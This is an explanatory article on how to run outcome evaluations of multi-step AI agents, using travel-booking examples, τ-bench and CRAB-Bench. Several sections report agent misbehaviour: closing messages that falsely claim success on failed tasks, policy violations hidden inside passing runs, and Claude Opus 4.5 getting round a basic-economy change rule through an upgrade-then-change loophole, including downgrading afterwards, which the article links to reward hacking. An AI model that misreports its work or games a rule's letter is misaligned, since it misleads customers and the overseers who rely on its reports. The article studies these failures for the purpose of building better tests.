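# Outcome Evaluation of Multi-Step AI Agents: Testing Whether a Delegated Task Was Completed

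## What an outcome evaluation measures

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a flight search and a booking system, that runs in a loop to take many steps toward a goal. In an outcome evaluation, a tester gives the agent a whole task, lets it work until it stops, and then checks whether the result exists, regardless of what the agent reported. Companies run these tests before releasing an agent to customers, and researchers run them to compare models.

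Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's transcript from its outcome, using the example of an agent that ends its work with the sentence "Your flight has been booked." The transcript is the full record of the attempt, including messages, tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state in which the agent leaves the systems it worked on, which here means whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The agent's closing sentence is part of the transcript, and it is weak evidence about the outcome because a language model can produce it whether or not the booking went through.

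Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success on tasks they failed. The study used 9,876 published attempts at the tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, by eight models current in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures the closing message claimed success. These false claims occurred in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but only 3% of the telecom failures, where the simulated customer also has tools and can check the state. The share of failures with false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Advani sorted the failures by matching phrases in the last message, a method that agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200. The score records only whether the end state was right, so the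 count probably includes attempts in which the agent changed the database incorrectly, which misinform the customer as much as attempts in which it changed nothing.

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, compares two yes-or-no judgments: whether the agent's recorded actions indicate that it completed the task, and whether its final report claims completion. An agent can also complete the task without reporting it, and a traveller who hears nothing may well buy a second ticket. Or it can fail and report the failure honestly. An outcome evaluation that grades only the end state gives zero to both an honest failure and a false success, though the traveller who reads "I could not book this" can still call the airline.

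### The basic terms

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can arrange a trip from Chicago to Pittsburgh with morning flights, three nights in a hotel of at least three stars, and a budget of $1,200. The tester turns this request into a *task* by adding a starting state (the flights and rooms on sale, the traveller's account and cards) and a condition for success. Each attempt is a *trial*, sometimes called a rollout or an episode. Because a model's output varies between attempts, testers usually run several trials of each task.

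The *environment* is everything the agent can read and change during a trial, including databases, tools and websites. A *policy* is the written rules the agent must follow, such as an airline's refund rules. A *grader* decides whether the trial passed. It may be code that looks up the reservations, a language model with a list of criteria, or a person. One task may have several graders, say one for the departure times and another for the amount charged.

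The word "harness" can mean two different pieces of software. The *agent harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, gives the model instructions and tools, executes its tool calls, returns the results and controls when the run stops. The *evaluation harness* sets up the test environment, starts the trials, records the transcripts and runs the graders.

### A score describes a model and its agent harness together

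Anthropic notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the model and the agent harness (the software around the model) working together. Published scores usually name only the model, though the harness can affect them considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. The model scored 45.9% with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models on the same public leaderboard, all tested with the standardized harness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, and among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model.

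In other measurements, the harness had a smaller effect. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared agent harnesses on the same coding tasks and found that pass rates for any one model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. Only the largest of those gaps was clearly distinguishable from zero. The amount of text the model had to process per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so the choice of harness affected cost far more than pass rate. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects software-repair scores for the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that gap may come from the difference between the two models. Stronger models may depend less on the software around them, though the gap that Zhang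 and colleagues cite for Opus 4.5 on a harder test is evidence against a general rule.

The evidence for customer-service tasks is thin. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the agent harness moved GPT-4o's score on 15 retail tasks by up to 0.267, or four tasks. Chance variation between single trials was 0.133, or two tasks, so the experiment could not confidently separate the harness's effect from chance.

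The size of the effect also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports how well rankings of the same models agree when the agent harness changes. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, where changing the harness could change which models ranked highest. The paper recommends that a company about to release a travel agent test the exact model and harness its customers will use, and that anyone ranking models run each one in several harnesses and report how much the ranking changes.

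### What narrower tests leave out

A single-answer test gives the model one prompt, such as "Which flights from Chicago reach Pittsburgh before noon?", and grades its response. These tests are easy to run and grade with an answer key. But they don't cover what happens after the answer, such as a fare selling out between search and purchase, the payment system rejecting a card, or the hotel no longer fitting the budget once the agent has paid for the flights. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent design, recommends evaluating an agent "as a system, not a model" because long tasks with realistic tools reveal failures that static question answering does not.

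A component test checks one step in isolation. For example, it might give the model the traveller's request and a list of tools, then check whether the model calls the flight search with the right airports and dates. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard uses similar tests. Developers can use a component test to find which part to repair, which is often hard to determine from a failed whole task. But an agent can do well on individual steps and still often fail the task. If a booking takes ten steps, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time independently of the others, it gets all ten right in $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of trials. Some errors also arise only when steps are combined. A sensible pair of flights for $700 and a sensible hotel for $600 together exceed a budget of $1,200.

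A path check compares the transcript with a prescribed sequence: search for flights, search for hotels, ask the traveller to confirm, pay. It catches an agent that paid without asking, but it also fails one that searched for hotels first and still booked the right trip. Anthropic found checks on the order of tool calls too rigid because agents regularly took valid routes that the test designers had not foreseen. It advises testers that grading what the agent produced is often better.

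Path checks need not prescribe a single route, however. TAE-Bench, the set of 191 long tasks in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), uses human-made graphs of all the evidence an agent may legitimately need. A tool call earns credit if it obtains a piece of that evidence or helps a different call obtain it. Two agents that solve the same tasks can still differ in how many of their calls earn credit.

An outcome evaluation accepts any path that leads to the right end state. It even passes an agent that opened another traveller's itinerary along the way, because reading a record does not change the database.

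### One trial of τ-bench, step by step

Sierra, a customer-service software company, released τ-bench in June 2024, and many later tests of agents that talk to customers build on it. The name stands for tool, agent and user. The benchmark is set in two simplified businesses, an online shop and an airline (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 conference version of the paper (Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes an abridged airline trial that shows how the parts fit together.

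Before the trial starts, a second language model, the simulated user, receives private instructions to play Mia Li, a customer who wants to change her most recent reservation so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If a change is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The agent does not have these instructions and must learn what she wants through conversation. It has the airline's tools and policy. According to the policy, the time is 3 p.m. on May 15, 2024, customers cannot change basic economy tickets, and they cannot cancel them more than 24 hours after booking.

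The customer asks for the change. The agent calls a tool that looks up the reservation in the database and finds a basic economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the previous day. The policy doesn't allow a change, but it still allows a cancellation because only 21 hours have passed since the booking. The agent explains this and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The customer tells it to cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool, which changes the reservation's status in the database to "cancelled".

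Each tool is an ordinary, deterministic program. The tools enforce some policy rules, for instance by returning an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin class, so the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for and enter the number.

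The simulated user is given the conversation but not the tool calls, so it cannot check what the agent tells it. It sends a stop signal when its request appears to be resolved, and grading begins. In one retail trial that Yao and colleagues reproduce, the agent and the simulated user both treated the matter as settled while one order still had the wrong address. The score also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice changed scores by up to 9 percentage points in retail tests.

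The grader multiplies two values, each of them 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first value is 1 if the final database is identical to the one expected database. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information as literal text. In one retail task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, refund the right credit card, make no other change to the database, and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. It may look up any other information and word its replies however it likes.

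This rule works only because the private instructions, combined with the policy, leave exactly one correct end state. If Mei Davis had no fixed preference between the return and the exchange, two good agents could leave the database in different states, and the grader would fail one of them. Sierra explained in its launch post, *𝜏-Bench*, that this restriction allows the test to be graded without a person or a language model.

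The original τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 15 tools for retail and 13 for airline, of which seven and six, respectively, can change the database. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail trials and 35% of the airline trials. On the successor, τ²-bench, the early-2026 models in the collection Advani studied passed about 78% in both retail and airline.

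The tasks have since changed. Princeton HAL's public leaderboard page, *Benchmark*, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Sierra has released a third version, described in *𝜏³-Bench*, with corrections and new kinds of task. In the new banking tasks, success still depends on making the correct updates to the database, regardless of how polished the conversation is.

Yao and colleagues note that a passing score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent might issue a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires, and the database would look the same as if the agent had asked for it.

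Later audits found many violations of this sort. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 check τ-bench transcripts from three 2025 models against the policy and judged that between 27% and 78% of the passing runs contained a violation. An automatic checker in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) flagged at least one broken rule in 48 of 58 τ²-bench transcripts with a perfect score, all from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures combine violations of very different seriousness, from a missing tool call to false information about the airline's rules, and they depend on how well software can read a transcript.

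*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an audit of 1,368 retail trials on τ²-bench. In two trials that received full marks, the agent changed a customer's address without first obtaining confirmation. A tester who wants to verify confirmation has to add a separate check for it.

### The parts that must work at once

A fault in almost any part of the test can look like a failure of the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher at Anthropic then found grading that was too strict, ambiguous tasks, and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. With the faults corrected and a less restrictive agent harness, the same model scored 95%. For a single trial of the Chicago to Pittsburgh booking to mean anything, all of these have to be right together:

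- the request, which must contain or let the agent find out everything the grader will check;
- the starting state, with at least one combination of flights and hotel that meets the conditions for $1,200 or less;
- the tools and databases, which must behave like a real booking system and start clean in every trial;
- the policy, which must not contradict the condition for success;
- the simulated user, which must keep to its instructions and answer the agent's questions consistently;
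- the agent harness, which should be the one that customers will use;
- the grader, which must accept every valid trip and reject every invalid one;
- the evaluation harness, which must run all of this and keep a complete transcript.

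## Writing down what counts as a completed task

Before anyone can grade the Chicago to Pittsburgh trip, a tester has to turn the traveller's words into conditions that a program can check against the booking database. Wang, Sivaraman and Li (2026), in *CRAB-Bench*, use this trip to explain how they built their test of travel-booking agents. In their version, the traveller can leave on any day from June 20 to June 25. As conditions on the bookings, the request looks like this:

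| Words in the request | Condition | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago to Pittsburgh | One flight on this route and one on the reverse route | Each flight |
| Morning flights | Departure time is in the morning | Each flight |
| Leave June 20 to 25 | Departure date falls in this range | Outbound flight |
| At least three stars | Rating is 3 or higher | Hotel |
| Three nights | Check-in on the day of arrival, return flight three days later | Hotel and both flights together |
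| Budget of $1,200 | The three prices add up to $1,200 or less | Hotel and both flights together |

An agent can check a departure time or a star rating from a single search result, but it needs the whole trip to check the dates and the budget. Changing one item can also make another unsuitable. For example, if the outbound flight moves from June 21 to June 22, a room that is free only for the nights of June 21, 22 and 23 no longer fits.

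Even the simple rows require decisions. A flight that leaves Chicago at 11:50 lands in Pittsburgh in the afternoon, and people could disagree about whether it is a morning flight. The question doesn't arise in CRAB-Bench, because every flight has a departure label of morning, midday or night. A company that tests its agent on a real timetable has to choose a cutoff and put it where the agent can find it. It also has to decide whether the $1,200 includes taxes and checked bags.

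The table describes what must exist at the end, but an agent could satisfy every row and still do damage. It might book two hotels and forget to cancel one, charge the card twice, or overwrite another customer's reservation. According to Anthropic, the first of three things the video-editing company Descript judges its agent on is that it doesn't break anything. To check for damage, the tester can define success as a specific difference between the states before and after the task. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software such as Slack and Google Calendar, defines success as whether the agent achieved the expected change in the environment. For the trip, the expected change is two new flight bookings, one new hotel booking and the matching charges. The tester can add that nothing else may differ, with exceptions for side effects such as the drop in free seats after a booking.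 The tester must also decide what to do about an agent that booked the wrong flight and then cancelled it. CRAB-Bench counts such cancellations without failing the agent for them, but an airline that charges cancellation fees might want to fail it.

### Why one expected trip is not enough

Suppose the database contains two suitable morning flights in each direction and three suitable hotels, and every combination costs less than $1,200. The traveller then has $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ good trips to choose from. A grader that compares the agent's bookings with one stored answer will fail eleven of them.

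τ-bench's private instructions avoid this by leaving only one correct end state, which works well for a return or a cancellation. For a trip, the simulated traveller would need a fixed preference for every detail, down to the airline and the side of the aisle, and few real travellers have one. Wang and colleagues describe another workaround, from an earlier test called UserBench, in which a language model wrote about 100 ready-made options and the agent picked from them. The agent then no longer has to fit flights and hotels together, which is a large part of booking a trip.

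Alternatively, a tester can store the conditions instead of an answer and accept any trip that meets them. But this also accepts bad trips that nobody thought to exclude. For example, if the condition is that the flight leaves in the morning, a morning flight with a nine-hour layover in Atlanta passes. The tester has to add a condition against it or make sure that the database contains no such flight.

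### How CRAB-Bench builds a task

If a tester fills the database at random, it may contain no trip that meets the conditions, or so many that almost any choice passes. Wang and colleagues solve this by generating the database from the conditions.

They represent each task as a *constraint graph*. Each node is something the agent must book, with a list of properties that can each take a few values. For instance, a flight has a time of day, a seat type, a seat position and a price. Some constraints hold in every task, such as the rule that business class has no middle seats. Others come from the traveller's request and apply either to one node (a morning departure) or to an edge between nodes (a total of at most $1,200). A valid solution makes one choice for each node and satisfies all the constraints. The Chicago example has three nodes, but the actual tasks have four because the traveller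 also wants to visit an attraction.

A program then builds the database in three steps.

1. It creates one or more *seed solutions*, which are complete valid trips. A constraint solver looks only at the properties that link items, such as dates and prices, and samples values that fit together. With those fixed, the program picks the remaining details of each flight, room and attraction at random from the options that meet the request.
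2. It adds items that break one requirement on a single item. For the requirement of a morning flight, it generates flights that leave at midday or at night but meet the traveller's other requirements for a flight.
3. It adds items that look fine alone but fit with nothing else. If every flight in the valid trips costs $350 and the budget is $700, a $400 hotel is such an item.

In the third step, two near misses could accidentally make a valid pair. For example, if every valid trip arrives on June 21, a room free only from June 23 and a flight arriving on June 23 are both near misses, but they match each other. So the program rechecks its list of candidates after each addition and drops any that now have a match.

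Wang and colleagues made 50 tasks with each number of seed solutions, 200 in all. The averages per task are:

| Seed solutions | Valid trips | Near-miss items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2,034 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2,024 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 2,007 |
| 4 | 52.9 | 2,009 |

The number of valid trips grows quickly because an agent can mix parts of different seed solutions. Two seeds with four items each give $2^4 = 16$ combinations, of which on average 7.5 satisfy every constraint. Wang and colleagues measure difficulty by dividing the number of valid trips by the number of near misses. This ratio runs from 0.05% in the hardest set to about 2.6% in the easiest. It is not the chance of guessing a valid trip, because it counts near misses as single flights, rooms and attractions but valid trips as whole combinations. In the hardest set, only one of more than $500^4$ (over 62 billion) possible combinations is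 valid.

The conditions across items appear to cause much of the difficulty. When the traveller's departure date was fixed, tasks had an average of 2.5 such conditions, and the four agents tested passed between 27% and 62% of the tasks. When the traveller could leave on any day within a five-day window, the average rose to 5.5 conditions and pass rates fell to between 8% and 33%, while the number of near misses stayed about the same. Flexible dates also give the agent more days to search, so the extra conditions may not explain the whole drop.

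A real search for flights to Pittsburgh would return many acceptable trips and far fewer traps than CRAB-Bench does. A CRAB-Bench score therefore measures how well an agent handles an unusually difficult set of options, and is weak evidence of how often it would satisfy an ordinary traveller with an easy request.

### Full marks or partial credit

CRAB-Bench passes a trial only if every check succeeds. Some checks cover the bookings, and others cover the conversation, including whether the agent booked what it had told the traveller it would book. With a cooperative simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with correct bookings in 76% of trials and passed the conversation checks in 62%, but did both in only 52%.

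If each condition $c_j$ is 1 when the agent meets it and 0 otherwise, all-or-nothing grading multiplies the conditions, and partial credit adds them up with weights $w_j$ that sum to 1:

$$\text{pass} = \prod_j c_j \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and developers need to see that difference. The failures in CRAB-Bench support this recommendation. Wang and colleagues sorted 356 trials with wrong or missing bookings and found that in 37% the agent could not handle the payment, in 23% it booked items that broke the traveller's requirements, and in 6% it booked only part of the trip. These faults all receive a score of zero, even though they need different fixes.

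Partial credit can misstate what the customer received, though. With equal weights on the six rows of the table above, a trip that costs $1,900 scores 5/6, or 83%, even though the traveller can't afford it. An agent that books the outbound flight and the hotel but no return has done most of the work, but it may have left the traveller worse off than if it had booked nothing. Partial credit also handles damage outside the task poorly. If the agent altered another customer's record, a tester can set the whole score to zero, however many bookings were correct.

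Averages of partial scores are also easy to misread. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted scores between 0 and 1 for many of its tasks and reports the average as accuracy, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 81.2% on the text tasks in September 2026 does not mean that it completed 81.2% of them. *OmniaBench* (2026), from teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University, records both a yes-or-no success label and separate scores on detailed criteria for each trial. Recording both is probably best for a company too, because it can use the share of complete trips to see what customers would get, and its developers can use the detailed scores to find what to repair.

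### When the right result is to book nothing

If the traveller's budget were $300 and the cheapest valid trip cost $650, the agent should leave the database unchanged and explain why to the traveller. Checking only the database isn't enough, because an agent that crashed on its first step would also leave it unchanged. The tester has to add a condition on the conversation, for example that the agent told the traveller that no trip fits the budget.

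In other tasks the agent should hand the customer over to a person. In one τ²-bench task, a customer has already flown part of a basic economy itinerary and wants to change the destination of the return. The agent should call the tool that transfers the conversation to human staff. CRAB-Bench requires the agent to offer such a transfer whenever it has booked only part of a trip. The trial fails whether or not the agent makes the offer, but the benchmark records separately whether the agent left the traveller stranded. Of the 102 trials that failed the checks on how a conversation should end, 96% failed because the agent did not make this offer. Refusal can also be one step of a longer task. In one task from τ-Knowledge, a newer test from Sierra, the agent has to make several correct changes and then refuse a customer claim that contradicts the policy.

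Anthropic advises testers to include tasks where an action is right and tasks where it is wrong. When it built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If every question had needed a search, developers could have raised the score by making the model search for everything.

The mix of tasks can decide which model looks best. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, ran three models four times each on τ²-bench's airline tasks. On two tasks where the expected result was a refusal or a handover, Kimi-K2-Thinking, the most cautious of the three, passed seven of eight trials, while GPT-5 and Mistral Large 3 passed four each. On a similar task where the expected result was a changed booking, Kimi passed none. Kimi would have ranked first on a set made up of refusals. CRAB-Bench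 has the opposite imbalance. Its generator guarantees a valid trip in every task, so an agent that never reports a task as impossible loses no points. A company that uses this method could add a second version of each task with a budget slightly below the price of the cheapest valid trip, so that no valid trip exists.

### Preferences the traveller has not stated

The Chicago request leaves the airline, the seat and the part of town open. The grader should accept any choice on details the traveller doesn't care about. If the traveller has a preference but hasn't mentioned it, the tester can put it in the simulated user's private instructions, so that the agent has to ask. In CRAB-Bench, for example, simulated travellers give the travel dates at the start, but give their names, dates of birth and preferences only when the agent asks.

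The instructions should also say which compromises the traveller would accept. An agent that finds no morning flight within the budget may reasonably ask whether a midday flight or another $100 would be acceptable. If the instructions don't cover this, the simulated user will make up an answer, and the conditions for success may no longer match what it agreed to. In τ-bench, Mia Li's instruction to cancel and rebook is one such fallback.

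Vague phrases such as "a nice hotel" are harder to define. A tester can replace them with a condition, perhaps four stars, or ask a language model or a person to judge the result. A third option is to drop the task. For OmniStepBench, Liu and colleagues wrote a contract for every task, listing the files the agent must produce and how to recognise a valid one, and removed any task they could not write a contract for or score reliably. Some of the remaining tasks are still open-ended, and a language model scores those against written criteria. A set filtered in this way probably underrepresents the vaguest requests that real customers make.

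### Tests of a good task

Anthropic offers three tests of whether a task is well defined. Two domain experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a trial passed. The task description should make clear everything the grader checks. The tester should also have a reference solution, a known result that passes every grader, which proves that the task is possible and that the graders can pass a correct result.

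Task writers can easily violate the clarity requirement by accident. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, asked the agent to write a script but did not say where to save it, and the grader checked one particular location. In the travel example, the same mistake would be to require a refundable hotel rate when neither the request nor the policy mentions one.

The program automatically produces CRAB-Bench's seed solutions, which can serve as reference solutions. Running the grader on a reference solution tests only whether it accepts one good result. To test whether the grader rejects bad results, it makes sense to also run it on a few deliberately wrong trips, such as one with a two-star hotel and one that costs $1,201.

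One τ²-bench task fails the test of two experts. A customer complains about a delayed flight for three passengers. Under the airline's policy, the agent can offer a certificate of $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The task's author expected a $150 certificate and no change to the reservation. In Cao's trials, agents read the clause differently. In one trial, GPT-5 concluded that it had to change the reservation first, so it changed the flights and then issued the expected $150 certificate. It scored zero because the changed flights did not match the expected database. All twelve trials by the three models failed, although at least three ended in repeated tool errors and so provide no evidence about the clause. Sierra later changed the expected answer to no certificate. Under Anthropic's rule of thumb, this task would have been flagged,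 because a pass rate of zero over many trials is a likely sign of a broken task.

Such faults can distort results for a whole benchmark. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) concluded that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had made the benchmark understate by nearly 50% how often frontier agents pass all five trials.

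### The agent that failed by finding a loophole

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model's launch announcement from November 2025, describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer wants to move a basic economy flight by two days. The airline's policy states that "basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the expected result was a refusal. Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy also lets every customer, including those in basic economy, change cabin, and lets customers in other cabins change flights. It proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight, which the grader marked as a failure.

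There is a good case that it should have passed. The policy permits each step, and the agent had no other source for the airline's wishes. The customer gets the flight, and the airline is paid for the upgrade. In another of the benchmark's airline tasks, a customer called Ivan Rossi wants to switch a basic economy booking to a nonstop flight, and the expected result is the same sequence of upgrading to economy and then changing the flight. If the airline has an unwritten rule against this, the task writers did not apply it consistently.

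The argument for failing the agent is that its workaround defeats the purpose of the rule. Airlines sell basic economy cheaply because the customer gives up the right to change. According to Anthropic's system card, a longer report on the same model, Opus 4.5 sometimes added a third step, moving the customer back to the cheaper cabin after the change. It also cancelled tickets and rebooked them, reasoning that this was not a "modification". If every customer could do this, the restriction would have no effect. The agent works for the airline, and an employee who spotted such a gap would probably ask a supervisor before using it. The system card describes the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions, and Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that in other contexts it could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying a rule or score in a way its designers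 did not intend.

The second argument is sound about how a company's agent should behave, but it does not justify the grade. An agent that always followed the spirit of the rule would pass the distressed customer's task and fail Ivan Rossi's. The score of zero therefore measured whether Opus 4.5 had guessed how the task's author interpreted the rule. This grading also hid a difference between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On a version that Anthropic had corrected, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic fixed other faults at the same time, so the loophole accounts for an unknown part of that gap.

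When Sierra revised the airline tasks for τ³-bench, it changed what the customers ask for and left the policy text alone. As Cao documents, Ivan Rossi now explicitly asks for the upgrade. Another customer, who has a family emergency and also wants to change a basic economy flight, now refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Both tasks have a clear answer again, but the gap in the policy remains, and the next author who writes a task about basic economy will run into it.

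Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 stopped using the loophole once the policy stated that the aim was to prevent any path to a change. Cao suggests a milder sentence, forbidding the agent to propose an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Ivan Rossi would have to keep his original flight under Anthropic's wording but could change it under Cao's. So could any other customer who knew to ask for the upgrade, while customers who didn't would be refused. An airline could also build the rule into its booking tool. Cao found two ambiguous clauses in τ²-bench's shop policy but no affected tasks, because the tools reject a second change to an order however the agent interprets the policy. The airline has to choose among these options, based on what it wants to sell, before anyone can write the expected result.

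## Choosing where the agent acts: simulated databases, copied websites or live sites

Once the tester has written down the conditions for the Chicago to Pittsburgh trip, the agent needs somewhere to book it. The agent can call tools that read and change a simulated database, as in τ-bench. It can use a browser on a real travel site or on a copy run by the tester. Or it can call tools simulated by a language model, which writes their replies from a written description and keeps track of what the database would contain.

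| Where the agent acts | Realism | Safety | Repeatability | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated database behind tools | No web pages, and only the situations the builders programmed | No effect outside the test | Exact reset | Data, tools and their tests, mostly written by hand |
| Copy of a website | Real browser work, usually on tidier pages than the original | No effect outside the test | Exact reset if the data stay fixed | A coding agent can build it, but people must check it |
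| Live website | The real pages, prices and defences against bots | Orders reach real businesses unless something blocks them | No reset, and the site changes between trials | Little to build, constant upkeep |
| Back end inferred by a language model | Plausible replies that may be wrong | No effect outside the test | Same starting facts, varying replies | Detailed scenarios and checks on the model |

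The test should normally use the same interface as the product. A company whose agent calls its own booking system through tools learns little from a browser test. If the agent books on other companies' websites, copies of those sites are better for comparing two versions of the agent, because both versions get the same flights at the same prices. The company still needs a smaller live test to find out whether the agent works on the current sites.

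### A simulated database behind tools

For the trip, the builders need tables of flights, rooms, customers, reservations and payments, and a tool for every action the agent may take. Each tool has to change everything that the real action would change. If the booking tool records a reservation but doesn't reduce the number of free seats, an agent can book three travellers into the last two seats and still pass. Resetting is simple because the evaluation harness only has to discard the changed database and load the stored one.

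Writing a simulated environment can take a long time. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, cite AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Its builders wrote about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, 40,000 for the benchmark and some 1,800 unit tests over 14 months. A test with two dozen tools, such as τ-bench, probably takes far less work.

A simulated database can also use a fixed date, as τ-bench's airline policy does, so that its flights never expire. But if a company changes its real booking tools and nobody updates the simulated ones, the test will measure how well the agent uses tools that no longer exist. A simulation also leaves out problems its builders didn't think of, such as a payment service that times out after charging the card.

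### A back end that a language model infers

Chuang and colleagues at PayPal wanted to still check the final state without having to write the database. Their method, Proxy State-Based Evaluation (February 2026), replaces the back end with language models and a written *scenario*. The scenario contains the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the system's starting facts, the expected final state, and the agent's expected behaviour. For the trip, the system's starting facts would include the flights and rooms on sale, and the expected final state would list the reservations.

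When the agent calls a tool, a language model called the *tool simulator* reads the starting facts, the current state and the agent's request, then returns a structured reply such as a booking confirmation. The *state tracker*, also a language model, then writes out what the database would now contain. It rereads the whole record each time because, if it only updated its previous answer, one mistake could persist through the rest of the trial. It enters a change only if the tool's reply reported success. When the conversation ends, a judge compares the final state and the agent's messages with the scenario to decide whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault.

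The abstract reports over 90% agreement between people and the judges, but agreement was lower on the most important question, whether the agent had completed the goal. Two experts labelled a sample of conversations, and both agreed with the judge on that question in 82.7% of cases. All three agreed in 94.7% of cases on whether the tool simulator had invented facts, and in the same percentage on whether the simulated user had. The three figures average 90.7%, which may be the source of the number in the abstract. Three-way agreement is a strict measure because a case also counts against the judge when the two experts disagree with each other. For a yes-or-no label, 82.7% three-way agreement means that the judge agreed with a single expert in between 82.7% and 91.4% of cases on average. The paper gives the sample size as 50, but 82.7% of 50 is not a whole number, so the sample or the calculation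 must differ from the description.

Three annotators separately checked 50 of the state tracker's intermediate states and judged 92% correct by majority vote. Tool simulators invented facts in 1.33% of trials with the default tracker and in 3.61% when the older GPT-4o did the tracking, because the simulators read their data from the state that the tracker writes. Invented facts also became more common when the team deleted facts from the scenarios, so this approach saves code but requires careful scenario writing.

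Scores depended heavily on the judge. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 85.8% of goals in the original configuration, 75.8% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and GPT-5 ran the simulation, and 86.6% when Gemini did both. The five agents ranked in the same order in all three configurations. A team could therefore use the method to choose between models, but it should be wary of telling customers that its agent completes 86% of requests.

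PayPal's scenarios often depend on a few facts, such as whether a balance is $450. A trip is harder to simulate this way. The agent may search dozens of dates, and the tool simulator may invent flights that the scenario does not list, perhaps giving a different price when the agent searches again. Two agents that make the same search in the same scenario can also get different replies. The method looks most useful early in development, before a company's engineers have finished the agent's tools.

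### Copies of websites

A copied website lets a browser agent work through search forms, calendars and checkout pages without affecting a real business. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) runs 20 such applications, each modelled on a familiar service. Each application runs in a container, a packaged program with its own files and data. The evaluation harness starts a fresh container before each task, which fixes both the version of the site and its contents.

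Two of the applications are travel sites, modelled on Google Flights and Airbnb. As of November 2026, OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-6.1 Sol had the best result on the 26 travel tasks, passing 57.7% of them. It passed 62.3% of all 300 tasks. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 had the same overall score but passed 50% of the travel tasks, two fewer than Codex.

If a copied booking site uses today's date, its tasks expire over time because booking pages disable past dates. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) solves this for six Russian-language mock sites, including ones for rail tickets and hotels. Before each run, its software moves all the dates in a task forward by the same number of days and rewrites the request to match. A three-night stay remains three nights, but a Tuesday-to-Friday trip may now include a weekend.

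Copied websites also take some work to run. *WebArena*, the 2024 forerunner of WebArena-Pro, has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, used only 660 of them because its researchers had trouble setting up the map site. A copy gives the tester access to the final state, but the code that checks that state can still be wrong. For REAL, a set of hosted replicas of sites such as Amazon and Uber, *WAREX* used a language model for grading because it was more accurate than the replicas' built-in state check.

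### How coding agents build the copies

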